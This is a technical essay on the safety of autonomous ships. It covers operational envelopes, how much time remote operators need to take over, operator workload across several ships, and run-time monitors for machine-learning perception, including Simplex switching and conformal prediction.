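The operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a standard for automated cars. Rødseth and colleagues propose the operational envelope (OE) for ships because, they say, the ODD does not include the human's control responsibilities. Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets and checks technical standards for ships, likewise describes the OE as an ODD extended with system configurations, transitions between states and the allocation of tasks to humans and automation.

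The difference has a lot to do with time. A slide comparing the two in *Who will be first* (Rødseth, 2022) lists a detection range of 50 metres and a "crew reaction time" of 2 seconds for a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. For a ship at 30 kilometres an hour, the range is 6,000 metres and the reaction time 12 minutes. These reaction times seem to be distance divided by speed, which would make them the time available rather than the time a person needs. They also assume a stationary obstacle. Another ship approaching at the same speed would halve the 12 minutes. Even so, a person in a distant control room can do something useful in six minutes and almost nothing in two seconds, so it makes sense to count that person as part of the ship's capabilities.

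Rødseth and colleagues give other reasons for keeping a human involved. Large ships are expensive enough to justify paying people to supervise them. Software also cannot reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do in a complicated encounter, though it can model weather and geography fairly well.

An OE requires designers to specify who is responsible in every condition, with no gaps or overlaps. Rødseth and colleagues try this on a return voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. They reduce its 20 legs and port operations to six general situations, such as transit in sheltered water. Covering energy production, cargo handling and navigation in these situations requires eight allocations of responsibility. For example, one allocation, in which the operator stays close to the controls, covers navigation both in port and in dense traffic. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge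 that researchers are still working on how to ensure that such a set is complete.

A 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* presents "operational envelope" and ODD as alternatives in its main text, and notes only in a footnote that the standards define them differently.

Under section 8.3 of the MASS Code, each ship should have a clearly defined OE, which includes the ODDs of all its relevant systems. The OE covers the ship's functions, area of operation, environmental limits and division of tasks between humans and systems. The ODD of each function should follow from a risk assessment. The ODD's documentation should include the conditions in which the function operates safely, reasonably foreseeable malfunctions, and the extent of human interaction. Because the documentation covers human interaction, the contrast with cars is less sharp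 in the Code than in Rødseth's papers.

Definitions of the OE also differ on geography. Rødseth and colleagues want to define it by general conditions, such as depth and traffic, so that a ship can move to a new area without starting its approval again if the new conditions are shown to fall within the old ones. IMO includes the geographic area of operations in the OE, so a move may well require revising the OE.

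The timing condition can be used to tell whether a ship that has lost a function is only in what the Code calls a degraded state or has left its OE. Losing one radar cuts T_DL from 607 seconds to 340. If the operator needs five minutes (300 seconds), the ship is in a degraded state. If the operator needs ten minutes (600 seconds), the ship was just within its OE with both radars working, but the failure takes it outside, so it should enter a fallback state. A list of equipment failures alone would not distinguish these cases, because the same radar has failed in both.

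### What has to happen during the transfer

An operator who arrives in time still has to take control. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), technical specification TS 8200, divides a transfer of control into engagement and disengagement. A controller, which may be a person or another system, engages by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. A control point is a part of the interface used to control the system, such as a switch or a function that accepts commands. Transferring control does not itself move the ship's rudder, so somebody still has to do that to change course.

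If the cargo ship's AI releases the rudder before the operator has engaged, nobody is steering, but if both can command the rudder at once, they may give contradictory orders. IMO's provisions for remote operation address both problems: there should be no loss of control during a transfer, only one location should be able to exercise control at a time, and both the ship and the ROC should show which location has control.

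Rødseth and colleagues handle the gap with a separate "transfer control" state. When traffic becomes too dense, the AI asks the operator to intervene but continues to steer. If the operator takes over, the transfer is complete. If T_DL expires first, the ship enters a fallback state, for example by stopping and holding its position. Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite Inagaki and Sheridan's (2019) criticism that one of the standard levels of car automation does not make this last step explicit. The fallback needs to be explicit because T_DL > T_MR is a claim about the longest time an operator will take, and eventually an operator will exceed that time by fainting or losing the link.

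The countdown should therefore stop when the operator has engaged the controls and the system has confirmed it, not when the operator presses "acknowledge". The crew in the engine control room on *Viking Sky* acknowledged all 18 alarms, and the ship still lost power.

According to ISO/IEC, an AI system is controllable only if it can present its state to the controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A ship that has lost its link meets neither condition for the operator ashore, however long its T_DL. For such a ship, reaching the handover limit has to trigger a fallback or a call to someone on board.

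### Limits for a function that has none

All this assumes that the system has limits somebody can know, which a neural network does not. ISO/IEC note that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so there may always be states that the designers haven't identified. If the designers cannot say when the network will fail, it is hard to see how they could calculate T_DL.

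But they can impose limits from outside. One way is to restrict the conditions in which the network operates, as Rødseth proposes, and there are at least two more.

The first is to limit how long the AI may spend on a problem. Fjørtoft and Rødseth give designers two options for states in which the AI may not find a solution: assign those states to the operator, who then has to supervise, or set a fixed time after which the system must call for help. Suppose the route planner in the 27-knot encounter gets 90 seconds to find a safe course. If it fails, the operator still has 607 − 90 = 517 seconds. This limit works even if nobody knows why the planner failed or whether another minute would have been enough.

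The other approach is to limit what the AI may do. This was the original idea of constrained autonomy in 2017, before Rødseth added the response times. An operator might allow the ship to choose its own manoeuvres as long as it stays within one nautical mile of its planned track and below 12 knots. The AI would need permission to exceed either limit. A few lines of conventional code can check a proposed course against these limits, and an inspector can read that code even if the planner is completely opaque.

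Neither limit ensures that the AI's perception is correct. A planner can find a course in two seconds that stays well within the permitted track but goes straight through a wooden boat the cameras have missed. The designers therefore also have to choose a restricted set of conditions and test whether the network detects ships early enough in them. For example, they might allow the ship to operate without continuous supervision only when visibility is above 6 nautical miles and at most three other vessels are nearby, then test how often the network detects a vessel too late. Testing it in these conditions is much more manageable than testing it in all conditions.

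Such a test gives a probability, while the formal scheme requires T_DL to hold in every state. If the system detects the other ship in time in all of 3,000 independent and representative encounters, the designers can be 95% confident that it is late in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 encounters. A ship that meets ten others a day could still have a late detection every hundred days. Most late detections would probably be harmless, because the other ship would also be keeping a lookout. But for a learned function, T_DL is a time that the system almost always provides, and the designers have to decide how often it may provide less and what will protect the ship when it does.

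## How long do people need to take over safely?

The operator's side of the timing condition is also uncertain, because T_MR is the longest time an operator will need, and people have no fixed maximum. An operator who is almost always ready within a minute may have just left the room when an alert comes. Designers therefore need to know how much response times vary and what makes them longer.

### The steps of a takeover

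Suppose the cargo ship calls while its operator is helping another ship. The operator has to:

1. notice the alert;
2. reach the right controls, which may mean changing consoles or walking back from another room;
3. understand where the other vessels are and what the AI is doing;
4. decide what to do;
5. act, for example by ordering a turn;
6. regain stable control, with the ship settled on its new course and the operator keeping up with the traffic again.

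T_MR covers the first four steps. The last two have to fit into the time that the designers set aside for the manoeuvre.

People don't always go through the steps in this order, and someone who starts quickly may still get stuck on a later one. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe uses the loss of Air France flight 447 as a warning to the designers of remote operations centres. On 1 June 2009, ice clogged the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automation handed control to the pilots. They were already seated at the controls, so the first two steps took almost no time. But they never worked out what the aircraft was doing, and about four and a half minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

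A published response time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing at which step the researchers stopped the clock.

### Drivers

Most measurements of take-over time come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from the alert, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They reported 520 mean times for different groups and conditions. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

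Differences in what drivers were doing explain part of the range. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. In a handful of studies, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, and drivers who got an audible alert were 1.41 seconds faster than those who got only a visual one. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over. Most of the studies tested each person in several conditions, so the published averages probably understate how long people need when they have to take over only once in a few months.

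In experiments that compared time budgets, drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over with a generous budget than with a tight one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they think they need to. When drivers have time to spare, they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel.

T_MR is awkward to measure because people's responses depend on how much time the test gives them. A test with plenty of time will overstate how long people need in an emergency. A test with very little time will produce fast responses, but some of the studies found that these came with severe braking or steering. The best option is probably to test people with the same time budget the real system will give them.

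Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers that were not urgent, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In their study, 26 people drove a simulated car at 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting second task. The drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The second task made responses slower and more variable. Some of the slowest drivers may have been in no hurry, but a ten-second limit would still have expired before they took control.

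A driver who has touched the brake doesn't necessarily have the car under control. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and defined the end of a takeover as the first deliberate input, which researchers usually take to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. In a set of experiments they compared, drivers reached this point after 2.65 seconds on average, but the experimenters recommended time budgets 6 seconds longer than that. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, which includes the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 for automated lane keeping.

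Even 15 seconds may not be enough for a driver to settle. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. That is more than ten times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, but the results are compatible because the meta-analysis measures the fifth step and the simulator study measures the sixth.

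An alert can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improved as the time budget grew beyond what the driver needed, then got worse when it became too long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The researchers suggest predicting each driver's takeover time from the situation and the driver's state, then adding a buffer, but they say this promising idea needs more testing.

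Drivers' takeover times don't transfer to ships. A driver is sitting at the wheel and can see the road, while an operator ashore may be far from the ship and unable to see the water around it. But practice, distraction and available time probably affect takeovers in a control room too.

### Ship's officers

There are far fewer measurements for ships, but Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, found a good substitute in the junior officer's call for the captain to come to the bridge. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running itself, and the captain has to reach the bridge, find out what is wrong and take over. The researchers sent a questionnaire to shipping companies and seafarers' associations, and 47 qualified captains answered it.

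The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and be ready to make decisions in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Experience made almost no difference to the estimates. The emergency average falls between the two minutes that Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow a busy ROC operator and the ten that they allow someone who may be asleep. In the 27-knot encounter, the slowest captain would have been ready only 7 seconds before the 607-second deadline.

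The captains surveyed also reported having an average of 10.3 minutes in their most recent emergency and 8.1 minutes in their most stressful one, of which they used about three. These averages don't show that every captain had enough time. A captain who needs ten minutes would be too late in an average stressful emergency. Collision avoidance was the most common kind of stressful call, which surprised the researchers because captains do it throughout their careers. They suspect that the junior officers had called too late.

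People recalled these times from memory, sometimes years afterwards, and nobody measured them. Captains also have to get to the bridge, whereas an ROC operator is probably already at a console, but a captain has a colleague to ask. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's briefing as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective. An ROC operator who takes over from an AI gets only the alarms, at least at first. The operator reaches the controls sooner, but may lose the time saved by taking longer to understand the situation.

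Simulators can provide better figures, since researchers can change one condition at a time. Veitch and colleagues (2024) did this with remote operators, varying the available time, the number of vessels and whether the operators had decision support. An ROC can also control these conditions when it sets up its desks and schedules. In a review of research on transparency in autonomous ships, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, so those are the situations to simulate first.

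### Why the mean is the wrong figure

Response times are skewed to the right because they can't fall below zero but have almost no upper limit. The few very slow responses are the ones that cause collisions. Eriksson and Stanton criticized designers of automated cars for moving from accommodating nearly everyone to designing for the mean or median response time.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the response times in an ROC follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The median is 60 seconds, and the spread of the logarithms (σ) is 0.6, which means that about two thirds of responses take between 33 and 109 seconds. The share of responses that take longer than t seconds is

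P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 60) / 0.6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in any spreadsheet. The mean works out at 72 seconds. If the designers use the mean as T_MR and provide exactly that much time, 38% of responses will be late.

More time helps a lot, as the σ = 0.6 column shows. The last column gives results for a group with the same median but a wider spread.

| Time available | Late if σ = 0.6 | Late if σ = 0.8 |
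| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 120 seconds | 12% | 19% |
| 180 seconds | 3% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 0.4% | 2% |
| 600 seconds | 0.006% | 0.2% |

The two groups would look identical in a report that gave only medians, but with five minutes available, the second group would be late about six times as often. Distraction widens the spread of response times, so an ROC that gives its operators extra tasks could make their response times more like the second group's without much change in the typical response.

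The designers have to allow 242 seconds, about four times the median, to keep late responses in the first group to 1%, and 383 seconds to keep them to 0.1%. These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve far from the median, where there is very little data. Many of the studies that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined had around 20 participants, far too few to show how long the slowest 1% of people take. Their meta-analysis found that response times varied more in conditions with longer mean times (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives designers some information about slow responses. But Zhang and colleagues warn against using it to decide what time budget is safe.

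Some people never respond. Experimenters usually left these drivers out of their averages, which makes the averages look better than they should. If 1% of alerts go unanswered because the operator is ill or out of the room, the share of late or missing responses can't fall below 1%, however much time the ship allows. Past a certain point, designers would do better to have the system call a second person than to allow more time.

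The nuclear industry has handled this by building in extra time. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard on operators' actions in nuclear plants, sets minimum times that designers must allow for an operator to complete a safety action. If the action is needed sooner, it has to be automatic. Under NUREG-1852, a 2007 report from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission on manual actions during fires, an action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the available time in a demonstration. To count as reliable, it also needs spare time to cover whatever the demonstration left out, such as a slower crew or worse conditions. Experts the Commission consulted suggested allowing about twice the demonstrated time.

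Doubling would not be enough in the ROC example. If the demonstration took the median 60 seconds, doubling it would give 120 seconds, and 12% of responses would be late. With a σ of 0.3, the same rule would leave only 1% late. Nuclear crews rehearse written procedures for the events they expect, so their times may well vary that little. An ROC would have to show that its own operators are as consistent before borrowing the factor of two. (Boeing's assumptions about how 737 MAX pilots would respond to a fault are the best-known warning against borrowed figures.)

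### One operator with six ships

So far the operator has been free to respond when the alert comes. Suppose instead that one operator looks after six ships, each of which sends an alert on average once every ten hours, and that each alert takes 15 minutes to handle. That makes 90 minutes of work every ten hours, so the operator is busy 15% of the time. If the alerts are independent, about 15% of them will arrive while the operator is handling another and will have to wait.

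Even an operator who is free 85% of the time will take some calls too late, because the waits are long compared with the deadlines. In the 27-knot encounter, the ship can manage for ten minutes. If the operator needs five minutes to get ready after finishing the previous call, any call that waits more than five minutes will be late. About two thirds of the calls that have to wait will be late, or one in ten of all calls. Six ships sailing around the clock make about 100 calls a week, so about ten would be late, even if the operator never needs more than five minutes to get ready. With three ships, the share of late calls falls to about one in twenty.

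Operators can do better than this by leaving a minor problem to deal with an urgent one. Sharing ships also helps. If two operators jointly look after twelve ships, a call waits only when both are busy, which happens to about 4% of calls instead of 15%. But whoever is free may know nothing about the ship that is calling and will take longer to understand its situation.

MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator came from a monitoring procedure, not from a calculation like this. Porathe (2022) explains in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* that the operator spent ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship every hour, checking its main readings to stay in the loop. Six ten-minute visits fill the hour, so every call interrupts a visit, and a 15-minute call uses up the time for one and a half visits.

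When a ship calls the operator between visits, the last visit ended 25 minutes earlier on average. At 12 knots, the ship has sailed five nautical miles since then. The operator will remember its cargo and route, but most of what they knew about nearby traffic will be out of date.

Porathe now jokes that five ships and a ten-minute coffee break would be better. He does think the number of ships should change with traffic, weather, the ship's technical condition, and the operator's experience and workload. A company that wants to fix the number at six for a whole voyage would need to show that six is safe in the busiest part.

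### When every vehicle calls at once

The calculation assumed that each ship's problems are independent of the others'. Suppose the six ships still call once every ten hours each, but all at the same moment. The operator is still busy 15% of the time, so a report on average workload would look the same. But five of the six calls have to wait, the last for 75 minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go on. The people who answer don't drive the cars. According to Future Transport News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*, Waymo calls them fleet response specialists, and they help when a car is uncertain, for example at a blocked junction. In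 this kind of remote assistance, a person may confirm whether an object is an obstacle or give the car a point to drive to.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a post published a few days later, Waymo described what went wrong. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and said it would adapt them to the current size of its fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

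Each request was reasonable by itself, and the staff could presumably have answered them all on an ordinary day, but a single event made many cars uncertain at once. A fog bank or a satellite outage could do the same to ships, and so could a weakness in the AI. If all six ships run the same neural network, weather that it handles badly on one ship will probably cause the same problem on any other ship nearby.

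Sharing operators between ships works well when calls are independent, but it helps much less when many ships call at once, because all the operators are busy. Assigning each operator ships in different sea areas would help, since a fog bank would then affect only one of that operator's ships, but it would not help with a faulty software update. Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request help less often. This shortens the queue but removes a human check in unusual conditions, so the company needs good evidence that the cars can manage without it.

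Designers should therefore calculate waiting times for the worst event that could plausibly affect their vehicles at the same time, as well as for an average day. Very little research on ships addresses this, and MUNIN's simulator trials were inconclusive even about two events at once.

### Telling the automation how ready the operator is

If response times vary so much, a single T_MR will either be too short for a busy operator or make the ship call far too early when the operator is already watching. Porathe proposes operator readiness levels, each with its own maximum response time, and the automation adapts its behaviour to the current level. Someone who has followed an encounter from the start may need only seconds, while someone who has spent the past half hour on another vessel will probably need minutes.

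The response times that Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest could serve as a first draft. They allow 10 seconds for an operator who is already supervising the ship, two minutes for one who is busy, and ten minutes for one who may be asleep. When the operator in the 27-knot encounter moves from the two-minute level to the ten-minute level, the handover limit has to move out by 3.6 nautical miles. If the new limit is beyond the sensors' range, the system should not allow the change unless the ship slows down or another operator is found.

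The levels would also help an ROC plan its shifts. Porathe suggests mixing port entrances and narrow passages, which need a high level of readiness and few ships per operator, with quieter stretches of open ocean. Much of this is predictable from the route and the usual traffic. In his 2021 paper on decision support, operators decide about what will happen one to ten minutes ahead, and the automation takes full responsibility for anything that needs a split-second response.

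A readiness level is useful only if it is accurate. The schedule may put an operator at the two-minute level, but once another ship calls, the level for the remaining five ships should drop until the call is over. The software can make this change automatically because it tracks which calls are open. Fatigue is harder to detect. In cars, Liang and colleagues regard steering and pedal sensors as well-tested ways to predict takeover time, but describe gaze-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors as still emerging. An ROC could start by recording how quickly its operators answer routine messages, though an operator who acknowledges a message in five seconds may still need five minutes to understand a collision.

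Paragraph 8.7.4 of the MASS Code requires "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise direct or supervisory control, so a designer can't meet it by showing that operators press a button quickly. The Code does not set a number of minutes.

Paragraph 8.7.2 is harder to reconcile with one operator looking after several ships. In it, IMO expects operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". A strict reading would rule out the six-ship desk, because an operator handling one ship is not prepared to take over another. A more lenient reading would allow it if every other ship could safely wait or a colleague could step in. The Code leaves this to the authority that approves the ship. That authority could reasonably ask what share of responses come too late, counting the time calls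 spend waiting, both on an ordinary day and when all the ships call at once.

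## How can a system tell that it is approaching its limits?

A handover limit is useless if the system can cross it undetected. Detection must also leave enough lead time for a handover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, defines lead time as the interval between an alarm and a specified failure.

### Monitors of outside conditions

The simplest monitors compare measurements of the ship and its surroundings with fixed limits. They work without access to the AI model, so its opacity doesn't affect them. Ugé and Hochgeschurz drew up such limits for their project's eight-hour periods without a bridge watch. When some limits are reached, the officer must take over immediately, while for others the officer comes to the bridge and decides whether the automation may continue.

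| Condition | Limit | Officer's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | 8 Beaufort or more | Take over |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Assess |
| Vessel to which the ship must give way | Will pass within 1.5 nautical miles in 12 minutes or less | Assess |
| Lost radar target | Within 12 nautical miles, with no AIS data | Assess |
| Area unsuitable for autonomy | 12 minutes away or less | Take over |
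| Radar, GPS, steering gear and other listed systems | Any one fails | Take over |

The values are preliminary, and the ship's master may adjust those that vary continuously, such as wind and visibility.

Lead times differ greatly between these rows. The route plan marks unsuitable areas in advance, so the officer gets 12 minutes' notice, but a radar failure may come with no notice. For visibility, the lead time depends on the traffic. If a ship relied on its cameras alone, a vessel closing at 27 knots would first appear at 3 nautical miles, 400 seconds before a collision. The cargo ship needs 133 of those seconds to turn, which leaves 267 seconds for the alert and the response. That is too short for an operator who needs five minutes.

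A monitor also depends on correct measurements. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of an automated truck leaving its ODD. The truck has to classify the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside the permitted range and then carry out its fallback manoeuvre. If its sensors mistake heavy snow for light snow, it will not recognise the problem or start the manoeuvre. The paper therefore suggests tracking how often the snowfall detector misses snow while the truck is in service.

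A frozen sensor is harder to notice because its readings look normal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information, incorrect thresholds and interrupted services among the ways monitors fail. For each condition, it recommends specifying the signal, its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. For example, if a visibility sensor is meant to report every ten seconds, the ship can raise an alert after thirty seconds without a report.

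A system may cross a limit repeatedly when conditions hover around it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of an ODD that ends when the delay on a communication link exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay is usually about that long, the vehicle may leave and re-enter its ODD many times in quick succession. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the alert might start at 250 milliseconds and clear only after the delay has stayed below 200 milliseconds for a minute.

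Even accurate monitors check only the conditions that somebody thought to list. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out that an operational design domain (ODD) is always an approximation of real conditions.

### Predicting when the ship will reach a limit

A prediction can give more notice than a fixed limit. For two vessels heading straight at each other,

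time to collision = distance / closing speed

In the 27-knot encounter, this gives the 800 seconds (13.3 minutes) between detection and collision.

Few encounters are exactly head-on, so ships also calculate when another vessel will be closest. If r is the other vessel's position relative to the cargo ship and v is its relative velocity,

time to closest approach = −(r · v) / (v · v)

Suppose the oncoming ship is 6 nautical miles ahead but on a parallel course 1 nautical mile to one side. The closest approach is again 13.3 minutes away, but at a distance of 1 nautical mile. This is inside the table's 1.5-mile limit, so if the cargo ship has to give way, the officer should get an alert when 12 minutes remain.

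The same kind of division works for other limits. If visibility is 6 nautical miles and falling by one every ten minutes, it will reach a limit of 3.7 in 23 minutes. These estimates assume the present trend will continue, so the edge of a fog bank or a sudden turn by a fishing boat can make them badly wrong.

Reachability analysis does not make that assumption. It calculates every position and speed that the ship and nearby vessels could reach within a given time, based on how sharply each can turn and how fast it can go. If any of these outcomes is a collision, the system raises an alert.

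Suppose the operator needs five minutes and the turn takes 133 seconds, so the alert has to come 433 seconds before a possible collision. A vessel 3 nautical miles ahead is sailing away at 15 knots, faster than the cargo ship, so no time to collision can be calculated. But if that vessel turned round, the two would close at 27 knots and cover 3.2 nautical miles in 433 seconds. A crude reachability analysis, which ignores the time the vessel needs to turn, would therefore trigger an alert.

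The lead time is guaranteed if the assumptions about speed and turning are correct. But planning for every possible turn causes constant alerts in busy waters, and the calculation omits any vessel the sensors have missed.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance uses such predictions to decide when to take control away from a complex controller. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known version, a complex controller normally runs the system, a simple safety controller stands by, and a simple decision module switches between them. Engineers need to verify only the safety controller and the decision module, so the complex controller can be a neural network. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the general idea. The 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope.

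The switching rule relies on what *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. At each step, the decision module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the result is still safe, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over immediately. On the cargo ship, the module might repeat this check every second.

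The safety controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed that even the safety controller doesn't need verification in advance if the system checks that controller's commands while running (*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, 2021). Their method uses no internal information about either controller. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

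ASTM International's aviation standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers unmanned aircraft with functions that have not gone through normal aviation assurance, including machine learning. A monitor switches to a recovery controller when the aircraft reaches a set threshold. The standard distinguishes this threshold from the bounds that the aircraft must never cross. The threshold has to leave enough room for the recovery controller to keep the aircraft within those bounds.

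The standard also allows a human to perform the recovery, but the threshold must then be much earlier. In the 27-knot encounter, an automatic safety controller could wait until the ships were a little over 1 nautical mile apart. An operator who needs five minutes would have to be alerted when they were 3.2 nautical miles apart.

ASTM also limits the protected region to conditions that the monitor covers and that the recovery function can recover from. On the cargo ship, a monitor that takes its list of nearby vessels from the AI won't react to a boat the AI has missed, however carefully engineers have verified the switch. The switch can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that Simplex originally protected only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system crash that stops the decision module removes the protection.

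### Signals from the model and its inputs

Designers can check whether the perception network itself is becoming unreliable by looking at its inputs, internal values and outputs. Most detectors give each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a low score can trigger an alert. Designers can also train several networks from different starting values and measure how much their answers differ. A third method, usually called out-of-distribution detection, identifies unfamiliar inputs by comparing each new image with the training images.

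Unfamiliar inputs can occur within the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained model only approximates its ODD and covers some parts of it poorly. For example, a ship's ODD may permit winter voyages even though the training set contains few pictures of sea ice.

These signals appear when the difficult image does, so they give little or no warning of the network's mistake, but they may still come well before a collision. If the network's confidence drops when another vessel is 6 nautical miles away, the operator has about ten minutes to respond.

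In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the operational design domain (ODD). Another compared the brightness, saturation and amount of detail in each image with the training set. The third recorded the range of the network's internal values when its detections were correct, and rejected detections with values outside that range. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training data.

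| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns. By this measure, the unfamiliar-input monitor was hardly better than chance on ordinary images, and only the monitor of internal values was clearly better. The three monitors tended to catch different errors, but together they missed about half. The test was strict about what counted as a correct detection, and the monitors were simple examples chosen to illustrate each category, so better designs may do better. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

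The unfamiliar-input monitor was more useful when the researchers degraded the images. In heavy artificial fog, it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the images the network got right, so it was effectively just detecting fog. In light fog, it caught only 37% of the errors. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught about a sixth of those errors.

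More sophisticated detectors use their own neural networks. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves them out because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain (ODD).

An alarm can also be correct but too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues studied this in *RESCUE* (2026), using simulated robot arms on LIBERO-Plus, a set of manipulation tasks with added disturbances. They saved the simulation at regular intervals and restarted it from each saved point, more than 128,000 times in all, to find out when a failing attempt could still have succeeded.

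One monitor raised an alarm when a robot arm had stopped making progress. It caught 87.9% of failures, with false alarms on 7.25% of successful attempts, but the alarms came at step 133 of 220 on average. Only 34 of the 66 failures had any point from which continuing or a scripted recovery was reasonably likely to succeed. In those 34, the last such point was typically step 64. Another monitor, which used the model's internal values, had a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new tasks was 26.5%.

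In the main tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening, judged by the average time and restarts needed to complete a task. This result doesn't carry over directly to ships, because every failure in the study was a timeout, whereas a collision is far worse than an unnecessary call to the operator. False alarms also lead operators to ignore later ones. The lateness is more worrying for ships because an operator cannot restart the encounter.

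### Conformal prediction

That jump from 5% to 26.5% shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic procedure. Applied to a network that classifies objects at sea, with a 5% error target, it goes as follows:

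1. Collect 500 labelled calibration cases that the network did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and take the 476th smallest, because 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, which rounds up to 476.
4. For a new object, keep every label whose score is no higher than this threshold.

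If the 476th score is 0.90, the network keeps every label to which it gives a probability of at least 10%. If it gives an object a 70% probability of being a buoy, 25% of being a fishing boat and 5% of being a wave, it keeps "buoy" and "fishing boat". The ship should then call the operator, because a fishing boat may move and a buoy won't. If only "buoy" remains, the ship can carry on.

The correct label is guaranteed to be among those kept at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds for any network, however bad, and requires no knowledge of how the network works, which makes it attractive for opaque AI. A bad network keeps more labels and calls the operator more often.

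The 95% is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, the true figure for a particular calibration set of 500 cases will usually be between 93% and 97%. A more serious problem is that averaging over new cases can hide consistent failure in some conditions. If 5% of objects appear in fog and the rest in clear weather, a method that is always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog still achieves 95%. Designers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough labelled cases from foggy days.

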